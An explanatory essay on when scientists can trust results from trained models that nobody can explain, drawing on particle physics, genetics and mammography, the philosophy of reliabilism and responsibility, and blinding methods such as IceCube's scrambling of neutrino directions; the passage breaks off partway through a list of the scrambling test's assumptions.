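# Trusting scientific results from models their users cannot explain

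## What is an unexplained model, and who relies on one?

An opaque model is a trained model whose users cannot explain, in terms they understand, how it gets from input to output, even if they can inspect its code and internal numbers. Several sciences now depend on such models for routine work. Particle physicists use them to identify what came out of a collision, geneticists to find where a person's DNA differs from the reference, and radiologists to look for disease in images. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) inventories more than 2,600 specialised AI models across the academic disciplines. The little over 600 scientists in its survey reported using these specialised models about as much as AI coding assistants.

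In all three fields, experts had already built tools by hand and could explain them step by step. Opaque models replaced those tools mostly because they made fewer mistakes. Scientists must therefore decide when they are justified in believing an output that nobody can trace.

### Training and testing

A trained model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. The input might be the pixel values of a mammogram, an X-ray picture of the breast, and the output a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means cancer is probable. The parameters start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. To train the model, a program runs the formula on examples (the training data) whose correct answers (the ground truth) are already known, measures how far the scores are from those answers, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would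 have reduced the error, and repeats the process. For example, *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026), from the team behind one of the large detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, describes a network with about 2.3 million parameters and a training set of roughly 260 million simulated examples. Nobody chooses the final parameter values, and training works whether or not anybody understands them.

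The source of ground truth varies by field, and it is never quite as certain as the name suggests. For a mammogram, it may be a biopsy result or a few years of follow-up in which no cancer appeared. Geneticists have a handful of human samples that laboratories have sequenced repeatedly until they agree on most of the sequence. Physicists cannot look up what happened in a real collision, so they train models on simulated ones, where the program records what it put into each event.

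A formula with millions of parameters can also memorise its examples, so a perfect score on the training data does not show that it will work on new data. Developers therefore keep some data out of training, freeze the parameters, and score the model only on this held-out data. In genetics, the held-out data can be a person's whole genome. *Improving variant calling using population data and deep learning*, which compares DNA-reading programs, used a genome known as HG003 that had played no part in training. The ATLAS physicists wanted to reuse their simulated jets in later analyses, so they split them into four parts and trained four networks, each on three of the parts. They then scored each jet with the network that was not trained on it.

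### Three jobs and the tools that used to do them

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN smashes protons together. A quark thrown out of a collision turns into a jet, a narrow spray of particles, before it reaches the detector, and physicists want to know which kind of quark started it. A particle containing a bottom quark lives for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough to travel a few millimetres before it decays, so some of the jet's tracks begin away from the collision point. ATLAS physicists used to identify these jets in two stages. Algorithms they designed by hand examined individual tracks or reconstructed the point of decay, and a classifier then combined the outputs. Only the first stage was hand-designed, because the classifier was also a trained model, in its last version a neural network with 44 inputs. The system's successor, GN2, drops the hand-designed stage and works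 directly from the tracks. In real collisions, it misidentifies charm-quark jets as bottom-quark jets at less than a third of the old rate.

Genetics has a similar sorting problem. A sequencing machine produces billions of short fragments of DNA, called reads, with error rates from about 0.1% to 10%. A variant caller is a program that lines the reads up against a reference genome and decides, wherever they differ from it, whether the person really has different DNA there or the machine made an error. *Best practices for germline variant and DNA methylation analysis* describes how the widely used GATK does this in four stages. It picks regions likely to contain variants, works out the candidate versions of the local sequence, computes the probability of the reads given each version, and uses that to compute the probability of each genotype. GATK relies on several textbook statistical models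 and a final filter whose features experts chose by hand to catch common errors, as Poplin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Creating a universal SNP and small indel variant caller*. They replaced all of these with DeepVariant, a neural network that classifies images of the reads and that made 4,652 errors per genome, compared with 9,531 for the next best tool.

Geneticists can find a variant in a person's DNA without knowing what it does. More than 98% of the variation observed in humans lies outside the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, where a change may affect how strongly a gene is active or in which tissue, or may have no effect. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that takes a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of kinds of laboratory measurement along them.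 A geneticist runs it on the sequence with and without the variant, and the difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect. AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest rival in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variant effects, though most of the rivals were also trained models.

The least satisfactory hand-built tool was radiologists' computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. It used features that its designers had defined in advance, so people could explain how it worked. By 2008 American radiologists were using it to read 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Applying Data-driven Imaging Biomarker in Mammography for Breast Cancer Screening*. They complained about the number of false marks, and later studies reported that CAD did not improve accuracy. The same paper attributes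 these problems to the hand-crafted features, which limited the software to human ideas of how the task works. Newer models for mammograms and chest X-rays learn their own features from the pixels during training.

### Open code is not an explanation

A model can be public and still be unexplained. Poplin's team rewrote DeepVariant from scratch to release it as open-source software, and the ATLAS Collaboration put part of its training data on a public portal. Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat the calculation for a given jet and get the same score. But they will have only a few million products and sums, with no guide to which of them correspond to anything a physicist would recognise.

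The users know the training data, the layout of the network and the error that training reduced. From these they can explain why the procedure tends to produce a network that sorts jets well, but not why this particular jet scored 0.93.

An expert can go further with GATK, whose statistics treat errors in separate reads as independent. Geneticists have long recognised that this is false, as Poplin and colleagues point out, but nobody could write down the correct formula for dependent errors. An expert could therefore identify the mathematical assumption that was wrong, which is a large part of an explanation's value, but could not correct it.

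### Keeping score on 1,000 images

Suppose a hospital tests a mammogram model on 1,000 images, 50 from women with breast cancer and 950 from women without it. The model scores each image, and the hospital chooses a threshold and flags images that score above it for further tests. Here are the counts for a strict threshold and a looser one.

| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy flagged | Healthy cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
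|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 38 | 12 | 38 | 912 | 76% | 96% |
| Loose | 45 | 5 | 190 | 760 | 90% | 80% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, 38 out of 50 at the strict threshold. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, 912 out of 950. Loosening the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, here finding seven more cancers but adding 152 false alarms. The loose row is invented, but the strict row is realistic, since *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, gives a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 96% for digital mammography.

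The area under the curve, or AUC, measures the model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases flagged at each threshold, from the corner where the model flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Joining just the two thresholds above and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.908. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen cancer image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The test contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.908 means the model ranks about 43,100 of them correctly. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

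None of the three figures depends on how common the disease is, which makes them convenient for comparing models but risky to rely on when using one. In the test, half of the images flagged at the strict threshold showed cancer (38 of 76). Cancer is much rarer in ordinary screening. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* reports that American radiologists recall 9% to 10% of the women they screen and that 4% to 5% of those recalled turn out to have cancer, which works out at four or five cancers per 1,000 women screened. With five cancers in 1,000, the same model at the same threshold would flag about four of them along with 40 healthy women. Only about one flagged woman in eleven would have cancer, although the AUC would be unchanged.

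Other fields use different terms and measures. Physicists call sensitivity "efficiency" and quote "rejection", which is one divided by the share of wrong cases let through (25 at the strict threshold, since the model flags 4% of healthy images). Geneticists prefer precision, the share of flagged items that are real, and often combine it with sensitivity in an average called F1.

### How a model can pass its test and the result still be false

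A good score on held-out data is evidence that a model will perform well on more data of the same kind, scored against the same ground truth, but a scientific result requires more evidence than that.

The people working with a model can influence its result without changing any of its parameters. A physicist might measure a quantity, get a number well away from the accepted one, and look for mistakes. She finds a real one, corrects it, and stops looking because the number now agrees. The correction was legitimate, but her decision to stop depended on the answer, so any mistakes that pushed the number toward the accepted value are still there. Choosing a threshold or deciding which data to exclude can influence the result in the same way. None of this requires dishonesty or changes the model's held-out score.

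The training data may also differ from reality from the start. Physicists train models on simulations that imperfectly represent both the physics and the detector. The ATLAS Collaboration states that the inputs to its networks, and the correlations between them, are distributed differently in real collisions than in simulated ones. A held-out test cannot reveal this difference because the held-out examples come from the same simulation.

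A domain shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Even if the training data were once a fair sample, a shift can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, a laboratory switches to another sequencing machine, or a model built on patients in one country is used in another. The mismatch between simulated and real particle collisions is also a domain shift. Hand-built tools can have the same problem. Experts had to retune GATK's statistical models manually for other sequencing technologies, but those models had named parts that they could adjust.

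Lastly, the model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. If a hospital happens to X-ray its sickest patients on one particular machine, traces of that machine in the image predict disease equally well in the training images and in held-out images from the same hospital. Jets from different quarks can differ in their typical momentum and angle within a simulated sample, and a network could classify them by those differences alone, so the ATLAS physicists resampled the jets until the distributions matched. They could do this because they had thought of the shortcut beforehand. A shortcut is the only fault described here that is clearly in the model itself, and the only one for which an explanation of the model would be the obvious remedy.

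### AI research assistants

In the examples so far, a person chose the question and the analysis, and the opaque model carried out one step. An AI research assistant does more of the work. It is a system built on a language model, a model trained to produce text, that plans and carries out research steps such as writing code, analysing data and drafting a paper. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the general design. The system receives a goal and a set of tools, breaks the goal into steps, runs several processes in parallel and corrects errors as it goes, though it can still make things up. The company's own Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés asked it how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was the explanation that his team had spent most of a decade working out and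 had not yet published. Other products also handle later stages of research. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a system that searches the literature, runs multi-step analyses and produces figures and manuscripts, while a second agent checks citations and calculations. Anthropic also notes that coding agents used in social science can take an idea and a dataset, write and run an analysis, interpret the output and repeat the process without a person intervening.

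Estimates of how much of this scientists hand over vary by source. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined 1,819 academic scientists' messages to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output after about a third of requests. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of about 207,000 research sessions, gives more weight to data analysis, which made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with its programming agent, Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The difference probably reflects the products more than the scientists. Delegation has gone furthest inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September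 that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A person had needed to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

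## Can a result be justified without an explanation?

Computer simulations led philosophers to take up this question before neural networks were common in science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not, at the time, know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. This can be temporary, since a student who does not know how a microscope works can learn. The opacity is essential if the person could never know everything relevant. Humphreys considers most simulations essentially opaque because they perform too many operations, too fast, for any person or team to follow. People then have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, which Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament. He was writing about science that people and machines do together, and set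 aside fully automated science as more interesting but further off.

The definition leaves open how much a person needs to know. People can trust a calculator's multiplication without understanding its circuits. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three things a scientist might want to know: which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and what happened when that code ran on particular hardware and data (run transparency). Knowing one does not guarantee knowing the others. Climate scientists can read every line of a climate model's code and still not know its overall algorithm, because programmers have added so many local fixes with no theoretical motive. In these terms, the ATLAS physicists know the algorithm that trained their network but not the one that training produced.

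Creel thinks scientists are right to want transparency, partly because it helps them catch errors they have no other way to find. Physicists at CMS, another large detector at CERN, considered using deep learning to decide which 100 or so collisions to keep from the 600 million that occur every second. Nobody can inspect the discarded collisions later, and some physicists called the prospect of using deep learning this way "a nightmare".

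How a network learned and what it learned are separate questions, and a scientist can answer one without the other. Computer scientists once tracked the information in a network's layers during training and saw two phases, in which the layers first gained information about the correct answer and then lost superfluous information about the input. Their data were dots on a sphere that represented nothing in particular, so the study showed only how the network learned. Physicists, by contrast, found out what a network had learned without examining its weights. The network looked for a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They reweighted the events so that the particle's mass no longer carried any information, then checked the network's performance. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer distinguish signal from background. For another, it still could until they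 also removed the information in a quantity related to the angles at which the decay products flew off.

### The argument from reliability

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that essential opacity is here to stay but deny that it rules out justified belief. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. It amounts to the following argument:

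1. Nobody can follow every step by which a large computation reaches its result.
2. A person can be justified in believing the result anyway, if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it tends to give a high proportion of true results.
3. Evidence from outside the computation can show that a process is reliable, as long as the methods that supply the evidence are reliable too.
4. Such evidence exists for this particular simulation or model.
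5. So a person can be justified in believing its result although nobody can follow the steps.

Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. Tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if today's good cup came from a reliable machine than if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

Ordinary reliabilism requires only that a process be reliable, not that anyone show it is. Durán and Formanek find this too lax for science. They think a researcher who relies on a checking procedure should be able to give reasons for it, and those reasons may depend on further procedures. For example, if a simulation of segregated neighbourhoods starts from a random layout, the reliability of its results depends on the random-number generator. They call this series of dependencies a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit that they cannot say where it ends.

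Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for trusting a result. They rate verification and validation, which they count as one source, the strongest. Verification checks that the code solves the intended equations, and validation compares the results with measurements. The second source is robustness analysis, which looks for results that hold across different models. For example, two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one built from individual people and the other from populations connected by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though they differed by 5% to 10% on how much of the population it would reach. The other two sources are the history of similar methods, including their failures, and expert judgement, which is weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They give no method for combining the four.

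Some of this evidence is weaker for a trained network than for a simulation. A network has no equations that describe its target, so there is little to verify beyond whether the software ran properly, and the case for trusting it depends mostly on validation. Robustness is also weaker evidence, since ten networks trained on the same images may agree because they all learned the same shortcut. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the position to machine learning and regroups the evidence under technical performance, scientific practice and acceptance by research communities. He compares this evidence to the case for trusting a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, what the observer already knows and a community competent to reject a bad observation.

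### Reliable on which cases?

No process is simply reliable. It is reliable on some class of cases, and the argument above does not tell anyone which class to use. Philosophers know this as the generality problem, and statisticians meet it as the choice of a reference class. Suppose researchers test a skin-cancer model on 10,000 images and get these invented results:

| Class of test images | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
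|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Light skin | 9,500 | 9,200 | 96.8% |
| Dark skin | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Dark skin, new camera | 20 | 18 | 90% |

A doctor now photographs a patient with dark skin, using the new camera, and the model reports that the mole is harmless. The process that produced this output is 95%, 60% or 90% reliable, depending on the row, and every row is a correct count from the same test. Choosing the narrowest class does not solve this problem, because the last row has only 20 images and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The narrowest possible class contains just this patient, for whom the model is either right or wrong.

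High overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a subgroup. Dark skin accounts for 5% of these images but 40% of the errors (200 out of 500). The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of patients: at a clinic where half of them have dark skin, the same model would be right only about 78% of the time. Small subgroups are the main concern, because poor accuracy on a large one would noticeably lower the average. If a model is 95% accurate overall, a subgroup with 60% accuracy can make up at most an eighth of the test set, even if the model makes no mistakes anywhere else.

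The example is realistic. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) discusses a melanoma network whose developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. They had trained it mostly on images of white skin, and it is unreliable on other skin tones.

A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough test cases and some reason to be treated separately. By this rule, the doctor should go by the 60% and treat any benefit of the new camera as unproven. But the doctor can do this only because somebody recorded skin tone. If the model has learned a shortcut, it may fail on a class that nobody thought to record, and opacity is then a serious problem for the reliabilist's argument.

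Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a good record on held-out data cannot by itself justify belief in a model's reliability. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use, a problem known as underspecification. Many real quantities also have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve, and no test set can include all of them. Scientists could discard the bad networks if they could see what rule each one had learned, but they usually can't. Duede's conclusion seems right for cases unlike the tested ones. For new cases drawn in the same way as the test set, the record is still good evidence, so the argument restricts reliabilism more than it refutes it.

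One of Durán's own examples is awkward for his view. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals and obtained an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not merely memorised the faces. Durán takes the AUC to mean that the network is right about 95% of the time, though strictly it measures how well the network ranks criminals above non-criminals. He still denies that the network's output would justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial traits alone are no basis for that belief and because developers can inflate accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

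If the network really gave true answers 95% of the time, though, a reliabilist should say that believing them is justified. The verdict makes more sense as a claim about whether the network would be as accurate on other photographs. Nobody should expect it to be, because there is no known reason why a face should reveal a criminal record, and the score most likely comes from some peculiarity of these photographs. Durán raises this doubt only in a footnote, but it is the version of his objection that a reliabilist can consistently make.

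### When the missing evidence is about the world

Sullivan builds a wider argument on the same kind of worry, but she asks whether a model helps people understand a phenomenon, which takes more than being justified in believing one output. She thinks people blame opacity too much, and that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is mostly what limits understanding.

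A transparent model can still fail to explain what it models. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can follow every move, but the model showed only how segregation could arise. It could not explain why real cities are segregated until researchers gathered evidence, some twenty years later, that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they live.

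Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. Deep Patient learned from the hospital records of about 700,000 people and predicted 78 medical conditions 15% more accurately than earlier methods. But it struggled to predict uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that the frequency of testing didn't help predict it, which suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The link between its predictions and the causes of disease is therefore uncertain. That link is much firmer for the melanoma network, because doctors already had extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer.

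The weakest inference comes from a study of a network that predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, the network identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers offered this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and facial shape. But the network was also using grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which are unrelated to prenatal hormones.

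The comparison is persuasive about where evidence is lacking, but less persuasive in treating the three networks as equally opaque. People can object to the grooming cues only because someone found out the network was using them. Sullivan agrees that a model known only by its inputs and outputs would explain very little, and she values techniques that show roughly which features a network uses. So her case is really that rough knowledge of what a network learned is enough when combined with good outside evidence, and that tracing the calculation in detail would add little.

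### Using an output without believing it

Scientists can sometimes avoid the problem by treating a model's output as a hint. Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are true. A chemist can get a hypothesis from a dream without having to show that the dream was reliable. Duede argues that a network's opacity does no harm to knowledge when the network is used for discovery, but becomes a problem when people treat its output as a claim that needs justifying.

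One of his cases comes from topology. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric quantities describing a knot were related to algebraic ones such as its signature, a whole number. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, so some relationship probably existed. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error and found that three quantities had most of the effect. From these they defined a new quantity, the "natural slope" of a knot, and conjectured how it constrained the signature. They searched for awkward knots, found counterexamples, revised the conjecture, and proved the revised version. The proof does not rely on the network, so if the network had been wrong, the mathematicians would have lost some time, but nobody would have come to believe a false theorem.

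In Duede's other case, seismologists wanted to know where aftershocks will strike. The best theory available had an AUC of 0.583, barely better than guessing. They divided the Earth into small blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock in the year after a main shock. The network reached an AUC of 0.85, and its map of probabilities looked quite unlike the theory's. The seismologists then compared known physical quantities with the network's map and found that three measures of stress, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede argues that a revised theory must be justified by its fit with physics and its own predictive success, whatever went on inside the network. Such a theory is less independent of the network than a proof would be, because an error in the earthquake data could make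 both wrong.

Scientists use opaque models for more than discovery. ATLAS physicists count a jet based on its score, rather than using the score to find another way of identifying the jet. A radiologist can order a biopsy when a model flags a mammogram, but not for every woman whose mammogram it clears. In such work, the model's output is part of the finding and needs its own justification.

### Who answers for the output?

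Scientists rely on instruments they could not build and on colleagues whose work they could not repeat, but Duede argues that reliance on deep learning cannot be justified in either of these ways. A mercury thermometer works through a regular physical process, and a simulation follows a procedure that people took from theory, so scientists have reasons to rely on them besides their track record. Nobody took a trained network's procedure from a theory. Scientists may also presume that a human expert is honest and follows the field's best practice, but they cannot presume this of a network. Duede thinks that reliance on deep learning can be justified, but that the justification will be of a new kind.

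Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, is more pessimistic. Modern research depends on collaboration, and no member of a large team can check everything the others do. Members must therefore trust one another, which goes beyond the way a climber relies on a rope, because trust can be betrayed. This kind of trust makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility. Scientists who use an instrument they do not understand are trusting the people who designed it and do understand it. With an essentially opaque model, there are no such people to trust, because even its developers do not know how it reaches its results. Researchers who printed a small patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture, were not entirely sure why it worked.

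Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek describe current practice well, but objects that their focus on reliability leaves out responsibility. Treating a scientist and a model as a single "extended" agent does not help, because the scientist would then be responsible for a part of that agent whose workings nobody can monitor.

*Of opaque oracles*, a reply in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes, as a counterexample. Nobody fully understands how it works, but biologists have good reason to rely on it, partly because it did well in blind tests on structures not yet public. According to the reply, a scientist needs compelling evidence that the model is reliable in a given context, and trustworthy people must have evaluated it properly, but no one has to understand its inner workings.

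Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), draws a bolder conclusion from AlphaFold. She holds that it produces scientific knowledge, and that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from scientific principles. She concludes that the network contains principles no human can state, and that science can collectively know things no individual knows. A biologist can decide whether to believe a predicted shape without accepting these conclusions.

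The reply refutes the claim that somebody must understand the model. It keeps Koskinen's demand for responsible people but makes them responsible for testing the model rather than understanding it. A team that tests a model carelessly is as open to blame as one that builds an instrument carelessly. But the testers can vouch for the model's results only in the kinds of case they tested. Proteins are well suited to such testing because laboratories can determine many structures independently and compare them with the predictions.

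The reply works less well for value judgements, which Koskinen also wants somebody to answer for. A hospital that sets a threshold decides how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, so someone can be held responsible for that choice. But nobody decided that the skin model would have its highest error rate on patients with dark skin. That resulted from training, and the testers could take responsibility for reporting it only if they had broken down their results by skin tone.

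## How does blinding protect a result?

People who test or use a model make many choices. If they can see how each choice changes the answer, their expectations can influence that answer. Blinding hides the answer, or the data that would reveal it, until they have fixed the method of analysis. Because blinding restrains people rather than the model, it works even when no one understands the model.

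Physicists used blinding long before they had neural networks. When Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, published in 1932, his calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus that had to be about 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to build it near, but not exactly at, that angle, and finished everything else before he learned the actual angle.

Klein and Roodman's 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describes three ways in which knowing the answer can bias it. One is tuning the cuts, which are the thresholds on measured quantities that most analyses use to select events. Several values of a threshold are usually equally defensible. Suppose 2,500 background events lie where a signal might appear, and ten successive cuts each keep 90% of the events that reach them. About 872 should survive. If the physicist chooses each threshold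 after seeing which value keeps more events there, and gains just 1% per cut, about 963 survive. The excess of 91 is three times the usual random fluctuation of about 30 (the square root of 872), so it looks like early evidence of a discovery. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that gaining 1% on every cut would take some effort or luck.

Physicists searching for very rare events can also be biased about single events. Nearly every event has something odd about it on close inspection, so they can find a reason to throw out an unwelcome one or keep a welcome one. Lastly, physicists may stop looking for mistakes once the answer agrees with what they expected. Klein and Roodman think this stopping bias is probably the most common of the three.

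The evidence that such biases have distorted real results is only circumstantial. Four measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s were all about 17 km/s too low. Klein and Roodman checked about 80 measurements of four particle properties and found that they clustered closer to the averages published before them than to the modern values. But physicists who share a faulty technique would produce the same pattern without any bias.

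### What physicists hide

Physicists can hide the region of the data where a signal would appear, which prevents them from tuning the analysis to the result or picking out single events. Physicists on the E791 experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory were looking for a kaon, a short-lived particle, that decays into a muon and an electron, which would break a conservation law. They hid the range of mass and momentum where such decays would appear, used events outside it to choose their cuts (the rules for which events to keep), and then looked inside. The region was empty, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay happens. The method requires physicists to know where the signal would be and to estimate the background inside the region from what they see outside it.

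A search for a new particle of unknown mass does not meet the first condition, and Klein and Roodman thought the method would be hard to use for one. *The facts and nothing but the facts*, an article in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry, describes how physicists looking for the Higgs boson got around this by collecting data in two rounds. By the end of 2011, they had seen hints of a bump at a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts. When new data arrived, they hid the part around that mass, used the rest to check their model of the background, and then looked at the hidden part, where they found the bump again.

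A secret offset works better for a precise measurement of a single number. The KTeV experiment measured a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, on which two earlier experiments disagreed. KTeV's fitting program added a secret random number to the result and sometimes reversed its sign. The random number was typically around 0.006, far larger than the precision of 0.0001 to 0.0002 that the physicists wanted. They could see how much a correction changed the result, but not whether the change brought it closer to either earlier value. This prevents stopping bias, because people can't stop at a convenient answer if they don't know what the answer is. KTeV removed the offset only a week before announcing its first result.

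An offset is hard to use when the result is a count, because anyone with the data can count the events. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which detected solar neutrinos partly through the neutrons they knock loose, instead changed the number of events in the data. It included an unknown number of nearly identical neutrons produced by cosmic rays and withheld an unknown fraction of all events, between 20% and 40%. Its physicists could study every kind of event without knowing whether the total would agree with their earlier measurement. The blind result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, and its difference from the earlier 5.09 million was well within the uncertainties.

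Physicists can also develop an analysis on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. An early search for gravitational waves used 10% of its data this way and left that part out of the final result. Data-selection cuts tuned to random fluctuations in the first part have no advantage in the second, so the method tests human choices on held-out data. On its own, it doesn't address stopping bias.

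None of these blinding methods corrects a badly calibrated instrument or a model trained on a faulty simulation. Physicists look for these errors with control samples, which are real data whose true content they know independently. Blinding also doesn't oblige anyone to publish a result they know is wrong. Klein and Roodman advise correcting mistakes found after unblinding and saying in the paper which changes were made after that point.

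### Neutrinos from the Milky Way

Scrambling is another form of blinding, in which physicists destroy the pattern that would be the signal and leave the rest of the data unchanged. The IceCube Collaboration (2023) combined scrambling with neural networks in *Observation of high-energy neutrinos from the Galactic plane*.

IceCube consists of 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole. Physicists expected neutrinos from the plane of the Milky Way because cosmic rays collide with gas there, but the detector records about 100 million muons from the Earth's atmosphere for every neutrino from space. Most of the expected signal comes from the southern sky, above the detector, where the Earth does not block muons. The team therefore used cascades, compact bursts of light that are easier to distinguish from the long tracks that muons leave. A cascade gives the neutrino's direction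 only to within about 10 degrees, but that matters less for a source as large as the Galactic plane.

Earlier selections relied on quantities such as an event's position in the ice and its total brightness. The new one used a series of neural networks, the fastest of which took about a millisecond per event, followed by a trained set of decision trees. It selected 59,592 events from ten years of data, about 21 times as many per year as the earlier selection, which kept 1,980 from seven years. Most of the selected events were still background. The team estimated that 87% were neutrinos made in the atmosphere, 6% were muons and only 7% were neutrinos from space, most of them from outside the Galaxy.

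The team fixed its tests before looking at the events' directions. For the Galactic plane, it prepared three templates, maps of where the neutrinos should come from according to models based on gamma-ray observations. The score for a template is

τ = 2 ln [L(n) / L(0)],

where L(n) is the likelihood of the recorded events if n of them came from the template, and n takes whatever value makes L(n) largest. A high τ means that the events fit the template much better than they fit a sky with no Galactic signal.

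To find out how high τ could get by chance, the team gave every recorded event a random right ascension, kept its declination and energy, and computed τ for the scrambled sky. Right ascension and declination are sky coordinates, like longitude and latitude. As the Earth turns, a detector at the South Pole sweeps evenly through all right ascensions while each declination stays at the same angle from the vertical, so background should be spread evenly in right ascension. Repeating the scramble many times gave the range of scores to expect without a Galactic signal, including the effects of any quirks in the detector.

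The p-value is the probability that background alone would produce a score at least as high as the real sky's. Physicists usually convert it into standard deviations (sigma, or σ) on a bell curve, and by convention they claim a discovery at 5σ. The best template had a p-value of 1.26 in a million, or 4.71σ. The other two reached 4.37σ and 3.96σ.

But the team had tried three templates and reported the best, which gave chance three opportunities. The probability that at least one of three tests reaches a given p-value is at most three times that p-value, so the team multiplied by a trial factor of three:

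| Tests counted | Probability by chance | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Best template alone | 1.26 in a million | 4.71σ |
| Three Galactic templates | 3.78 in a million | 4.48σ |
| All ten tests in the paper's summary | 12.6 in a million | about 4.2σ |

The factor of three is conservative, because the templates are similar and so are not three independent chances of a false positive. The last row, which the team did not calculate, is for readers who think a strong result in any of the other searches, such as those using catalogues of known sources, would have been equally newsworthy. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, argue that no single definition of the search is correct, and that physicists should state which one they used. The evidence is strong with either factor.

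The correction matters much more in a wide search. The same team scanned the entire sky for single bright points, which amounted to about 500 trials. The brightest point in the northern sky had a p-value of about 1 in 2,550 before correction and 0.28 after, which is unremarkable.

### Why a bad template could not create the signal

If the team had drawn the Galactic plane in the wrong place on its map, neutrinos from the plane would match the map less well, and τ would fall. The team would score the scrambled skies on the same wrong map, so they would still show how high τ could get by chance. An error in the networks' estimates of direction would likewise blur a real signal, but it would be equally present in the real and scrambled skies.

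If there is no signal, the real sky is just another random arrangement of the same events. Among 999 scrambled skies, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest score, however the team computes the score. Using an opaque model in the computation therefore doesn't make a false alarm more likely, even if the model is poor. A poor model only makes the team more likely to miss a real signal.

This depends on several assumptions:

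- Background must be evenly spread in right ascension at each declination. The IceCube team describes it as largely so. Cosmic rays do arrive slightly unevenly, by about one part in a thousand, but that could shift only about 60 of the 59,592 events, and the best template fitted 748 signal events.
- The networks must not be able to tell an event's right ascension. They work from the light in the ice, and because the Earth rotates, the same pattern of light can come from any right ascension.
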